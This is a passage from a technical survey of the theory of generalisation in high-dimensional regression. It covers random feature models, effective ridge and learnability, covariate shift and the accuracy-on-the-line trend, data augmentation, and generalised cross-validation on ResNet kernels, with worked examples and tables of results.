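Canatar and colleagues also found that a trained network with 50,000 hidden units followed the theory only up to a certain sample size, and they attribute the departure beyond it to the network's finite width. For inputs on the sphere, they calculated that deeper ReLU networks have kernels with flatter eigenvalue spectra. The eigenvalues of the higher-degree functions then add up to a larger built-in ridge while the network learns the simpler functions, as the weak directions did in the example.

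### A fixed budget of learnability

A kernel that makes some functions easier to learn must make others harder to learn, and Simon and colleagues proved an exact version of this. For a model trained on noise-free labels from a function f whose average square is one, they define the learnability of f as the average, over all inputs, of the product of f and the model's prediction. It is 1 if the model learns f perfectly and 0 if the prediction is unrelated to f.

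Now add up the learnabilities over a complete set of uncorrelated functions. The total depends only on the eigenvalues k of the training kernel matrix K:

total learnability = tr K(K + gamma I)⁻¹ = the sum of k/(k + gamma)

Without a ridge penalty, every term is 1, so the total is m for any kernel and training set for which K is invertible. A ridge penalty makes the total smaller. This law holds without any approximation or limit, unlike the formula for the test error. Simon and colleagues checked it on ten points around a circle. The ten learnabilities added up to the number of training points exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks.

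The average learnability of the i-th eigenfunction is λ_i/(λ_i + kappa), up to the approximations in the error formula. The equation for kappa therefore limits the sum of these learnabilities to m. In the example with m = 200, the 100 strong directions account for about 92 of the total. The 10,000 weak directions account for the other 108, which is more than half, although each has a learnability of only about 0.01.

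The law also limits what kernels can learn. The parity of d inputs, each +1 or −1, changes sign whenever any one input does. For odd d, and any kernel that depends only on the lengths and inner products of the input vectors, at least 2^(d−1) uncorrelated functions are no harder to learn than parity. The learnability of parity is then at most m/2^(d−1), so its test error is at least (1 − m/2^(d−1))² when m is below 2^(d−1). With 21 inputs, reducing the error to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible input vectors. The result applies to the neural tangent kernel of any fully connected network.

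Simon and colleagues also used the effective ridge to explain an observation about training time. In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues had found that after a given number of training steps, a network's test error hardly depends on how many training examples it has, unless the network has already fitted them all. They named this the deep bootstrap. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, with m/gamma corresponding to training time. Early in training, gamma/m is much larger than kappa would be without a ridge, so kappa is roughly gamma/m and the sample size makes little difference at a given time. Late in training, the data determine kappa, and further steps change little. Kernel regression on digits reproduced the pattern that a deep convolutional network showed on CIFAR-10, and the change between the two regimes came at about the predicted time.

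Their derivation of the test error is not a proof because, like the earlier ones, it assumes that one can replace the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones. The predicted error nevertheless agreed with experiments on synthetic data, digits and photographs, mostly using networks with four hidden layers of 500 units each. The agreement was still good in one experiment where they reduced the width to 20.

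### Random features on structured data

These formulas all describe either linear regression or kernels of infinitely wide networks, so they cannot show what happens as the width changes. In *Anisotropic Random Feature Regression in High Dimensions*, Mel and Pennington (2022) calculated the error of the random feature model for Gaussian inputs with any covariance and a linear target in any direction. They used the linear pencils that Adlam and Pennington had introduced, adding blocks for the covariance of the target's weights. The calculation reduces to one equation in one unknown.

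Without a ridge penalty, one can rewrite that equation as

min(m, n1) = the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + kappa) + n0 omega/kappa

where omega is the average eigenvalue of the inputs times (eta/zeta − 1), with eta and zeta calculated for inputs of that average variance. This is the equation for ridge regression with two changes. The smaller of m and n1 takes the place of the sample size, so a shortage of hidden units raises the effective ridge in the same way as a shortage of examples. And n0 omega, the built-in ridge from the nonlinearity, takes the place of gamma.

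For the ReLU, n0 omega is about 0.36 times the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the example with strong and weak directions, this is a ridge of 40, four times the ridge from the weak directions. An infinitely wide ReLU model with m = 200 therefore has a kappa of about 0.39 instead of 0.091. Its error on a target in the strong directions rises from 0.012 to 0.11, while the contribution of label noise falls from 0.74 s to 0.35 s. The nonlinearity increases the total error here unless s is above about 0.24.

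The ridgeless error depends on the width in the same way as for isotropic data, except that the missed part of the target is now the sum of λ_i β_i² kappa/(λ_i + kappa). Above the threshold, kappa no longer depends on the width, so the error falls steadily as the network grows. Mel and Pennington also proved that the bias never rises with width, for any covariance and target.

Mel and Pennington define alignment by comparing two targets of equal variance on the same inputs. One target is more strongly aligned than the other if the ratio of its squared weight β_i² to the other's never falls as the eigenvalue rises. This condition is stricter than having a higher cumulative curve in the sense of Canatar and colleagues, and many pairs of targets satisfy neither. They proved that stronger alignment never increases the test error, the bias or the ratio of bias to variance, though it can increase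 the variance.

Generalised cross-validation still holds for these models, and its correction factor does not depend on the target. Better alignment therefore reduces the training error and the test error by the same proportion, when both include label noise. Simulations with m = 4,000, tanh activation and inputs on two scales agreed well with the formulas.

### Several peaks in sample size, one in width

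The noise column of the example has two peaks. The lower one, near m = 110, comes from the 100 strong directions, and the weak directions smooth it by acting as a ridge penalty. At m = 10,100 the model has just enough examples for all the directions, and the error diverges. *A Theory of High Dimensional Regression with Arbitrary Correlations* (Mel and Ganguli, 2021) had shown that inputs with several scales can produce a series of such peaks in linear ridge regression. It connected the peaks to a sequence of abrupt changes in the model's behaviour as data accumulate. The same changes explain why a well-aligned target needs far fewer examples.

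Mel and Pennington found the same in random feature models. In one example, the n0 directions split into three equal groups, with eigenvalues 1,000 times smaller in each group than in the one before. With an almost linear activation, the error peaks as the sample size m passes n0/3, 2n0/3 and n0. At each of these points the kernel matrix gains a new group of eigenvalues, the smallest of which are close to zero. Making the activation more nonlinear raises the built-in ridge, which removes the peaks one by one, starting with the peak from the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

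Adding parameters can also produce peaks in the error curve of linear regression. *Multiple Descent* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) showed that the curve can have any number of peaks at chosen places, because the distribution of each added input coordinate can be chosen to raise or lower the error.

Widening a random feature model usually produces no extra peaks in the error, whereas increasing the sample size m can produce several, because f can come close to 1 at several values of m. When only the width n1 changes and there is no ridge penalty, the factor that amplifies the error depends only on n1/m and diverges only at n1 = m. Mel and Pennington proved that the ridgeless error has at most one peak as the width grows if the target is aligned, meaning that β_i² does not fall as λ_i rises. For targets that lie mostly in the weak directions, their calculations showed a second peak.

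The curve for an aligned target can still have long plateaus and steep drops that Mel and Pennington call cliffs. Suppose there are 300 directions, in three groups of 100 with eigenvalues 1, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², and the activation is linear. With 90 hidden units, kappa is about 0.11, and the model misses 10% of the variance of a target in the first group. With 110 units, the hidden layer captures all of the first group and starts on the second. Kappa drops to about 0.000009, and the missed fraction drops with it. If the target has some variance in the second group, the missed fraction drops steeply again at 200 units.

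Mel and Pennington plotted a case much like this with m = 1.2n0, using the best ridge constant at each width. The peak at n1 = m disappeared, but the cliffs remained. A ridge penalty can suppress amplified noise, but the cliffs occur because a narrower network cannot represent part of the signal, and no ridge penalty can correct that.

Such cliffs are unlikely with ordinary activations. The plotted example had an omega of 10⁻¹⁶, while the ReLU's omega is about a third of the average eigenvalue. With the ReLU in the 300-direction example, going from 90 to 110 units reduces the missed fraction only from 49% to 41%, with no cliff at 100.

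### The replica calculation and other losses

d'Ascoli, Gabrié and colleagues (2021), in *On the interplay between data structure and loss function in classification problems*, studied the same model at the same time with the replica method. Their equations are more complicated than the single equation of Mel and Pennington, but they also cover other convex losses, including the logistic loss that people commonly use for classification. A label in their main experiments is the sign of b·x, flipped with some probability.

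The study compared isotropic inputs with inputs in which a tenth of the directions had ten times the variance of the others. The target's weights were either much larger or much smaller along these strong directions. Simulations with only 100 input dimensions matched the theory closely. When the target lay along the strong directions, the error fell at smaller widths and reached a lower final value. When it lay along the weak directions, the error was generally higher than for isotropic inputs.

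The one exception was a very wide network trained with squared loss on noisy labels, where the poorly aligned target had a lower error than the isotropic one. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant strong directions act as regularisation. Mel and Pennington point out that the result does not contradict their theorem, because the theorem compares targets on the same inputs and here the inputs differ too.

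Switching from squared to logistic loss, with the same small ridge penalty, removed the double descent peak when the labels were clean and greatly reduced it when they were noisy. Logistic loss also gave a lower error than squared loss in very wide networks once the target was sufficiently aligned, and its advantage grew with the alignment. With squared loss, the interpolation threshold was always at n1 = m. The training loss for logistic regression never reaches exactly zero, but it came close at a smaller width when the target was well aligned.

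d'Ascoli and colleagues then varied the alignment in real images. They reduced digits and photographs of aeroplanes and cars to their 100 directions of largest variance, and rescaled these directions to keep, remove or reverse the differences in variance. The natural scaling gave the lowest errors and the reversed one the highest, and the logistic loss again had its largest advantage when the task was easiest. They note that this seems at odds with experience in modern deep learning, where squared loss often does as well as the usual classification losses. Networks that learn their features may be able to find the important directions under either loss, or the difference may come from having more than two classes.

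## 2021: training and test inputs from different distributions

The formulas so far assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. In practice the two often differ, for instance because the test images are blurred or taken from a new camera angle. This is called covariate shift when the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. In *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (2021), Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington calculated the exact error of the random feature model under covariate shift. They wanted to explain why many image classifiers' accuracies on a shifted test set, plotted against their accuracies on the original one, lie close to a straight line.

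### Measuring a shift direction by direction

The training inputs are Gaussian, with variance λ_i along the i-th eigenvector of their covariance matrix. The test inputs are also Gaussian but may have a different covariance. The overlap r_i is the variance of the test inputs along the i-th training eigenvector, so r_i = λ_i when there is no shift. The target is linear with independent random weights of variance 1/n0, so on average it depends equally on every direction.

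Least squares shows how the overlaps enter. With more examples than dimensions and no ridge, the estimated weight along direction i has a variance proportional to s/λ_i, where s is the variance of the label noise. The test inputs multiply that variance by r_i. The expected error is therefore

s n0/(m − n0 − 1) × the average of r_i/λ_i

Suppose a third of the training eigenvalues are 2 and the rest are 1/2, so their average is 1. If the test inputs are isotropic, with every r_i equal to 1, the average of r_i/λ_i is 1/6 + 4/3 = 1.5, and the shift raises the error by half. The error rises because the test inputs vary more than the training inputs along the directions where the training inputs varied little.

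A shift can also reduce the test error. Tripuraneni and colleagues used a family of test distributions in which r_i is proportional to λ_i raised to the power theta, rescaled to keep the average variance at 1. Theta = 1 means no shift, and theta = 0 gives isotropic test inputs. At theta = 2, the overlaps are 2.67 in the strong directions and 0.17 in the weak ones, and the error falls to 0.67 of its unshifted value.

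### Which shifts are harder

For linear regression, one number determines whether a shift hurts. The random feature model's weighting of the directions depends on its width, ridge and activation, so a shift might hurt one network and help another. Tripuraneni and colleagues looked for a condition that does not depend on the model. They call one shift easier than another if its average overlap is no larger and the ratio of its overlaps to the other's never decreases as λ_i increases. Mel and Pennington's condition for better alignment has the same form, with the target's squared weights in place of the overlaps.

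In the example, a larger theta always gives an easier shift. But many pairs of shifts cannot be ordered, because one has relatively larger overlaps at both ends of the spectrum or in the middle. Tripuraneni and colleagues constructed such a pair with four groups of directions, using shifts that rearranged the same four variances. Only one ratio was out of order, but the two error curves crossed as the network widened. In a longer paper, they showed that changing the activation could also reverse the order. They derived upper and lower bounds for shifts that cannot be ordered against the unshifted case. These bounds are tight when the ratios are only slightly out of order.

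### The error of random features under a shift

The effective ridge kappa depends only on the training distribution and the model, so a shift leaves it unchanged. The average fit still misses a fraction kappa/(λ_i + kappa) of each target weight, and the shift only changes how much each miss costs. If the training and test inputs have the same average variance, the bias (with the prediction averaged over weights, inputs and noise) is

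the average of r_i [kappa/(λ_i + kappa)]²

The squared factor is largest for small λ_i, so a harder shift always gives at least as large a bias.

The variance need not follow the same order. The part that remains at infinite width is proportional to the average of r_i λ_i/(λ_i + kappa)², and the factor multiplying r_i peaks where λ_i equals kappa. With few examples, kappa can be as large as the largest eigenvalues, and the absorbed noise then adds the most error in the strong directions. An "easy" shift puts more weight on those directions, so it increases the variance. The theorem on total error therefore requires s to be at most omega, the built-in ridge from the nonlinearity.

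Tripuraneni and colleagues gave an example with m = n0/4, a ReLU and eigenvalues of 4 and 1/4, where kappa is about 3.75. Easier shifts lowered the error at s = 0.25, which is within that limit, but raised it at s = 4, which is beyond it. When they chose the best ridge for each shift, easier shifts again lowered the error, as expected.

### Why the errors lie on a line

Above the interpolation threshold and without a ridge, the formula separates into a part that does not depend on the width and a part that does. Let M be the average of λ_i kappa/(λ_i + kappa), the missed part of the target under the training distribution, and let M* be the same average with r_i in place of λ_i. Then

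shifted error = its value at infinite width + slope × (M + s)/(n1/m − 1)

slope = (omega + M*)/(omega + M)

Without a shift, the slope is 1 and the last term is the excess error found earlier for a finite network. The shift multiplies this excess by a constant, so plotting the shifted error against the unshifted error as the width varies gives a straight line.

Gaussian equivalence explains why the slope does not depend on the width. To predict at a new input, the model in effect regresses that input's n1 features on the features of the m training inputs, then applies the resulting coefficients to the training labels. This is a least-squares problem with n1 samples and m unknowns. The "noise" is the part of the new input's features that the training inputs cannot predict. Its variance is proportional to omega + M*, which depends on where the test inputs lie but not on the width. The error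 in the coefficients is this variance divided by roughly n1 − m, so changing the width rescales the error by the same factor wherever the test inputs lie.

For the earlier two-eigenvalue example, with the ReLU, m = 2n0, s = 0.1 and no ridge, the formulas give:

| theta | factor in linear regression | slope | error at n1 = 1.1m | n1 = 2m | n1 = 10m | infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 2.82 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.073 |
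| 1 (no shift) | 1 | 1 | 3.14 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.109 |
| 0 (isotropic) | 1.5 | 1.14 | 3.62 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.162 |
| −1 | 1.83 | 1.23 | 3.94 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.198 |

The slopes are closer to 1 than the factors for linear regression, because the built-in ridge limits how much noise the model picks up in the weak directions.

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that beyond the threshold, the gap between the errors on a harder and an easier shift never grows with width, which is the robustness in the paper's title. For isotropic test inputs, the gap in the table shrinks from 0.48 at n1 = 1.1m to 0.05 at infinite width. Measured by the ratio of the errors, though, the larger model is less robust here. The shift raises the error by 15% at n1 = 1.1m and by 49% at infinite width, because widening removes the part of the error that the shift affects least.

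The errors stop following the straight line below the threshold, where kappa changes with the width. A very narrow network predicts almost nothing, so its error is close to the target's variance, which is 1 on both distributions. For isotropic test inputs, the line would instead give a shifted error of 1.18 when the unshifted error is 1. A ridge penalty also bends the line, but only slightly in the cases Tripuraneni and colleagues calculated.

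In simulations with 512 input dimensions and 1,024 examples, the measured errors agreed well with the formulas across a range of widths and shifts. The straight lines for one hard and one easy shift also agreed well with the theory.

### Differences in scale and the choice of ridge

These results require the training and test inputs to have the same average variance. Standardising the data often ensures this, and Tripuraneni and colleagues treated the general case in the longer paper. The effect of a mismatch depends on whether the activation's average slope changes with the scale of its input. The ReLU's average slope is 1/2 at any scale. For the activation x exp(−x²), the average slope is 2.8 times as large on inputs of variance 1/4 as on inputs of variance 1. A network trained at the larger scale and tested at the smaller one therefore responds 2.8 times as strongly as it should.

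Shrinkage partly corrects this excess response. Widening the network reduces the shrinkage, so beyond the threshold it can increase the bias and even the total error. In the example that Tripuraneni and colleagues plotted, tuning the ridge on the shifted distribution stopped the error from rising with width.

For infinitely wide networks and equal scales, the best ridge does not depend on the shift. The total ridge on the kernel XᵀX/n0, including the built-in part, should equal s. If the target weights are random with equal variances, ridge regression with this penalty computes their posterior mean, which gives the best possible prediction at every input, so it doesn't matter which inputs the test distribution favours.

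At finite widths, the choice of tuning data does matter. In calculations with s = 1, Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the error fell steadily with width when they tuned the ridge on the shifted distribution. When they tuned it on the training distribution, the error still peaked under hard shifts, though no longer at n1 = m.

### Does the model explain the trend in real networks?

The best-known example of the trend comes from Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who found in 2019 that an improvement of 1.0 percentage point on the CIFAR-10 test set tended to go with an improvement of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same task. The random feature model predicts a slope above 1 for hard shifts and below 1 for easy ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues plotted published results for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and found slopes consistent with this prediction,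 1.37 on greyscale images and 0.95 on images whose labels human annotators agreed on. Real classifiers also depart from the line at low accuracy, as the theory suggests.

Since the random feature model learns no features, Tripuraneni and colleagues concluded that the trend probably comes from high dimensionality and has little to do with deep learning as such. The theory shows that a line can arise without feature learning. But it is weaker evidence about why the line arises in practice, because the models on the theoretical line don't vary in the same ways as those on the empirical line.

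In the theory, all models on the line have the same kind of features and fit the training data exactly. They differ only in width, and some have lower error only because their predictions depend less on the random initial weights. Averaging the predictions of enough narrow networks, whatever their width, would lead to the same end of the line. The image classifiers also differ in architecture and training, and many presumably improve because they learn better features. The theory uses squared error, while the classifiers are compared by accuracy. Tripuraneni and colleagues did not try to calculate 1.7 or 1.37 from the images' covariances.

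Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) tested the theory more directly in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*. They started from a related observation by Christina Baek and colleagues that the disagreement between two trained networks on the shifted data is also linear in their disagreement on the original data, apparently with the same slope and intercept as the error. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so one could use it to predict how much a shift will increase the error.

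Lee and colleagues measured disagreement as the mean squared difference between two models' predictions. If two ridgeless random feature models share their training set but have different initial weights, they disagree only because of their finite width. Their disagreement is twice the excess error in the formula above, on either distribution. So beyond the threshold it follows an exact line with the same slope as the error's line, but it passes through the origin, which the error's line generally does not. For isotropic test inputs in the table, using the disagreement line to predict the shifted error of an infinitely wide network gives 0.124 instead of 0.162.

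Two models with independent weights and independent training sets also follow a line with this slope, but models that share weights and have independent training sets do not follow a line.

The experiments used ReLU random features with 1,000 training images, 3,072 input dimensions and widths from 3,000 to 49,000. The shifted data were artificially corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and tissue slides from a different hospital. Lee and colleagues calculated the slope of the predicted line from the estimated covariances. Disagreement between models trained on the same set followed this line on all three data sets, but the error did not follow a clear line, especially on Tiny ImageNet and the tissue slides.

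They attributed this to a change in the relation between inputs and labels, which covariate shift excludes. The argument from Gaussian equivalence suggests there may be another cause, because a different labelling rule on the test inputs would change the error at infinite width but not the excess that a narrower network adds. It should therefore move the line without bending it. On real images, the theory predicted how the models' outputs vary better than it predicted their errors.

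Changes in the labelling rule may matter more than covariate shift in some fields. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a study of financial forecasting with random features, cites evidence that such changes can be more common than covariate shift in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden confounders. It identifies only two earlier papers on how random feature ridge regression performs outside its training distribution. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) extends the exact formulas to training that stops early, deriving the error under distribution shift for linear random features trained by gradient descent with very small steps.

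### Training sets that mix several distributions

A training set can itself mix inputs from different distributions. In *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data*, Dabo and Bigot (2026) let every training and test example have its own variance for each input coordinate. They used Gaussian equivalence and operator-valued free probability to derive formulas that depend only on these variances.

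To test the predictions, Dabo and Bigot measured how much each pixel varies within each of the ten classes of handwritten digits, then generated Gaussian inputs with those variances. With only 300 training examples and a cubic activation, the predicted test error closely matched the simulations, including a peak near n1 = m. Unlike neighbouring pixels in a real image, the coordinates of these inputs were independent.

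Mixing distributions can also make the error peak more than once as the network widens, in addition to the usual peak at n1 = m. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* shows that this happens if one group of examples has much larger inputs than the rest. Errors on the large inputs dominate the squared loss, so a narrow network fits that group almost as if the others were absent. Its error peaks when n1 equals the size of that group, if the group has fewer examples than the inputs have dimensions. A wider network has capacity left for the smaller inputs, and the error peaks again at n1 = m.

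With more groups on well-separated scales, a peak appears each time the width reaches the combined size of the groups fitted so far. In a simulation with groups of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples and variances from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, the peaks appeared at widths of 50, 150, 350 and 600. Extra peaks also appeared with inputs from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, though the labels were synthetic and the two groups' variances were artificially made to differ by a factor of 1,000 or more.

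The paper warns that such peaks could widen the gap in error between groups of people. In its main example, however, one group's inputs are a scaled-down version of the other's. The variance of the target shrinks by the same factor as the error, so the error relative to that variance is the same for both groups. The concern applies more clearly when the groups' covariances differ in shape, a case the paper also simulates.

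### Data augmentation

Practitioners often change the training distribution on purpose by adding altered copies of the training examples. The simplest alteration is to add independent noise of variance v to every input coordinate. For a linear model with weights w, averaging the squared error over this noise gives

(y − w·x)² + v |w|²

which is ridge regression with gamma/m = v. Other alterations penalise some directions more than others. Blanking out pixels at random, for example, penalises each weight in proportion to the average square of its pixel.

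Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, derived the test error for a broad class of alterations, including ones that change the labels. Their formula uses the means and covariances of the original and altered features, and it applies to any network in which only the last layer is trained. The main difficulty was that an altered copy depends on its original, whereas the usual calculations assume independent examples. In the simplest case, where the alterations leave the average features and labels unchanged, augmentation helps if it adds variation along directions that carry little information about the target, and hurts if the resulting penalty falls on informative ones.

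Morisset and colleagues tested the formula on a model that predicted the central 5 × 5 pixels of handwritten digits from the other 759. They augmented the data by adding noise, blanking out random pixels or replacing random pixels with noise. When the model used the raw pixels, the formula's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the measured errors. With a nonlinear feature map, they were slightly off around the peak. All three kinds of augmentation reduced the error when data were scarce, mostly by lowering the variance.

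In synthetic experiments where the model's features differed from those that generated the labels, augmentation hardly raised the bias unless the augmentation was unrealistically strong. The mismatch already caused so much bias that the little added by augmentation made no visible difference. The proven bound on the formula's accuracy weakens rapidly as the ridge shrinks, so Morisset and colleagues kept gamma/m at 0.01 or above in one set of these experiments.

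## 2022: predictions checked on real networks and data

The population error formula assumes that the features behave like Gaussian variables, but it had predicted the error of kernel regression on digits and small photographs when researchers treated the whole data set as known. From 2022 they ran harder tests, using features from deep image networks and making predictions from training data alone.

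Such tests can address three separate claims: that a formula predicts the error of kernel regression on real features, that a frozen kernel predicts the behaviour of a finite network trained by gradient descent, and that the theory explains how a trained network acquired its features. The evidence is much stronger for kernel regression than for trained networks, and so far there is little evidence about where features come from.

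### Kernel regression on the gradients of a ResNet

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, computed the empirical NTKs of ResNets, a standard family of deep convolutional networks for images, with between 18 and 101 layers. Some of the networks had random weights, while others were pretrained on ImageNet and given a new random output layer. The largest network has 44 million weights, and so 44 million features per image, but its kernel matrix has only one row per training image, or at most 75,750 rows.

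They ran one ridge regression per class and added up the squared errors. The data sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), Flowers-102 and Food-101. For four pretrained networks, they compared the proportion of test images that the kernel misclassified with the proportions for fine-tuning, which continues to train all the weights on the new task, and last-layer regression, which uses only the outputs of the final hidden layer as features.

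| data and network | regression on the last layer | regression on the empirical NTK | fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The kernel makes 20% to 56% more errors than fine-tuning, but it is far better than the last layer alone. A theory that predicts the kernel's error therefore applies to a classifier that is close to useful.

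### Why norms and sample eigenvalues mislead

Many classical bounds on test error increase with |w|/√m, the length of the fitted weight vector divided by the square root of the sample size. For a random ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, this ratio rose with m, so such bounds would increase with sample size even though the test error of the ridgeless fit fell.

The reason is that the target's weight vector b is extremely long. With noise-free labels, the minimum-norm fit is the projection of b onto the space that the training features span, so it can't be longer than b. The fit's length kept growing faster than √m, and Wei and colleagues conclude that one should treat b as infinitely long. The target's variance stays finite because the large weights lie along directions with tiny eigenvalues.

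Label noise can also be treated as part of a noise-free target. If the labels contain noise ξ, one can add an artificial feature √t ξ with weight 1/√t, which reproduces the noise exactly. As t shrinks to zero, ridge regression on the enlarged problem becomes the same as on the original one. So no experiment on high-dimensional data can distinguish label noise from a complicated target, and Wei and colleagues left noise out of their main analysis.

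The population formula requires the eigenvalues of the true covariance, and the sample eigenvalues approximate them poorly. With a pretrained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the sample eigenvalues were still changing as the sample size m grew, so a decay rate fitted at one sample size could be wrong for the population.

### Estimating test error from the training set

Generalised cross-validation gets around both difficulties. Peter Craven and Grace Wahba introduced it in 1978 as a modification of leave-one-out cross-validation, in which one refits the model without each training example in turn and tests it on the missing one. Ridge regression requires no refitting. The calculation that gave the effective ridge also shows that an example's error in the full fit equals its error in the fit without it, divided by 1 + δ. Since δ is nearly the same for every example,

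test error ≈ (1 + δ)² × training error

where both errors include any label noise. The average of 1/(1 + δ) over the examples is exactly the average of gamma/(k + gamma) over the eigenvalues k of the training kernel matrix K. This gives the estimate

GCV = training error / (average of gamma/(k + gamma))²

If the kernel matrix of four training examples has eigenvalues 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, and gamma = 1, the fractions gamma/(k + gamma) are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average is 0.4, so the estimated test error is 1/0.4² = 6.25 times the training error. If the labels are ±1, their squared components along the four eigenvectors add up to 4. If these are 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the labels lie mostly along the leading eigenvector. Multiplying each by its squared fraction and averaging gives a training error of 0.063 and an estimated test error of 0.40. With the components in the reverse order, the training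 error is 0.51 and the estimated test error is 3.2, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

As gamma shrinks to zero, the training error vanishes, but in the first case the estimate settles at 0.50. (Four examples are far too few for the estimate to be reliable, and serve only to show the arithmetic.)

The same eigenvalues also give the effective ridge, since

1/kappa ≈ tr (K + gamma I)⁻¹

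In the example, kappa is about 0.63 (1/1.6), compared with gamma/m = 0.25. A sum over all the sample eigenvalues can be accurate even when the individual eigenvalues are not.

### How close the estimates came

More than 90% of the GCV estimates were within 0.09 of the measured test error, in both absolute and relative terms, across a wide range of sample sizes and ridge constants. They stayed accurate at the ridge constant with the lowest test error, where the training error was far too small to predict the test error. The estimates were nearly perfect for large gamma and slightly off for small gamma, and they tended to improve as m increased at fixed gamma.

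Wei and colleagues compared GCV with the norm |w|/√m and with a formula that uses only the eigenvalues. That formula assumes the target has no preferred direction, and they gave it an advantage by fitting its signal strength and noise level to the measured test errors. The correlations with the measured test error were:

| data and network | GCV | eigenvalues only | norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
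| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The norm has the wrong sign everywhere. The eigenvalues alone do well on CIFAR-10 and fail completely on Fashion-MNIST.

This is good evidence that the formulas work for kernel regression on real features, but GCV has limits as a prediction method. It needs no test set, but it does require the training labels and the kernel matrix at the sample size in question. It estimates squared error, not the share of images misclassified. Because it in effect tests the model on left-out training examples, it cannot detect a distribution shift.

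### The local law behind the proof

Adlam and Pennington had derived GCV for Gaussian inputs in the proportional limit. Wei and colleagues proved a version that assumes a local random-matrix law but nothing about the ratio of features to examples. While the Marchenko-Pastur law describes the histogram of all the eigenvalues in the limit, a local law gives error bounds at finite sizes, and the kind they need also covers individual directions.

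Write c for gamma/m, S for the sample covariance and Σ for the true one. Besides the formula for kappa above, the law states that for any fixed vector v for which v·Σv is not too large,

v · c(S + cI)⁻¹ v ≈ v · kappa(Σ + kappa I)⁻¹ v

In words, a finite sample with ridge c acts like the whole population with ridge kappa, in each direction separately. Now set v equal to the target's weights b and differentiate both sides with respect to c. The left side becomes the training error divided by c². The right side becomes

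(dkappa/dc) × the sum of λ_i β_i²/(λ_i + kappa)²

Multiplying both sides by kappa² turns the left side into GCV and the right side into the population error formula. A second argument, which requires a slightly stronger form of the law, shows that the population formula is close to the actual test error.

With features and labels scaled to have an average squared size of at most one, the gap between GCV and the test error is at most of order 1/(c√m), up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of m. If c is fixed, the bound shrinks as the sample grows. But in their experiments, Wei and colleagues kept gamma in the same range for every m, so c fell like 1/m and the bound grows like √m. Only the first half of the proof still gives a useful bound there. GCV therefore worked in the experiments even though nobody had proved that it should in that regime.

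The local law has also not been proved for the gradients of a ResNet. Antti Knowles and Jun Yin proved it in 2017 for features that are linear combinations of independent variables. Wei and colleagues could not check the law directly, since it involves the unknown Σ and b, but they checked one consequence, that Y(K + gamma I)⁻¹Yᵀ should depend on the sample size and the ridge only through kappa. When they plotted this quantity, after rescaling, against the estimated kappa, the curves for different sample sizes almost coincided.

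In *Anisotropic Local Law for Non-Separable Sample Covariance Matrices*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) have since extended the law to nonlinear features. Their result covers, for example, σ(Wx) for a fixed matrix W and inputs x with independent coordinates, when the numbers of features and training examples are comparable. It still doesn't cover the experiments, because real pixels depend on one another and a ResNet has far more gradients than there are training images.

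Fan and colleagues also describe a simple case where the law can fail. Each Gaussian input is multiplied by its own random scale, chosen so that the covariance stays the same. Every projection of the data still looks well behaved, but the lengths of the inputs now vary. This variation also breaks the derivation of GCV, because δ is proportional to the squared length of the example, so no single factor converts training error into test error.

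### Why pretrained features generalise better

Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of pretrained kernels decay more slowly than those of random ones, so the images occupy more directions. Slower decay on its own would raise the error, but pretrained kernels still have lower error because the target is better aligned with their leading eigenvectors.

To measure the two effects, they assumed that λ_i falls like i^(−1−g) and β_i² like i^(−h). The target's variance along direction i then falls like i^(−1−g−h). A model trained on m examples learns roughly the first m directions, which leaves variance of order m^(−g−h) in the rest, and with the best ridge and no noise, the test error should fall at this rate. They estimated g from the growth of tr K⁻¹ with the sample size, and h from the labels and the estimated kappa, without relying on individual sample eigenvalues.

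| data and network | g | h | predicted rate g + h | measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, random | 0.657 | −0.462 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.353 | −0.149 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, random | 0.535 | −0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.270 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, random | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
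| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |
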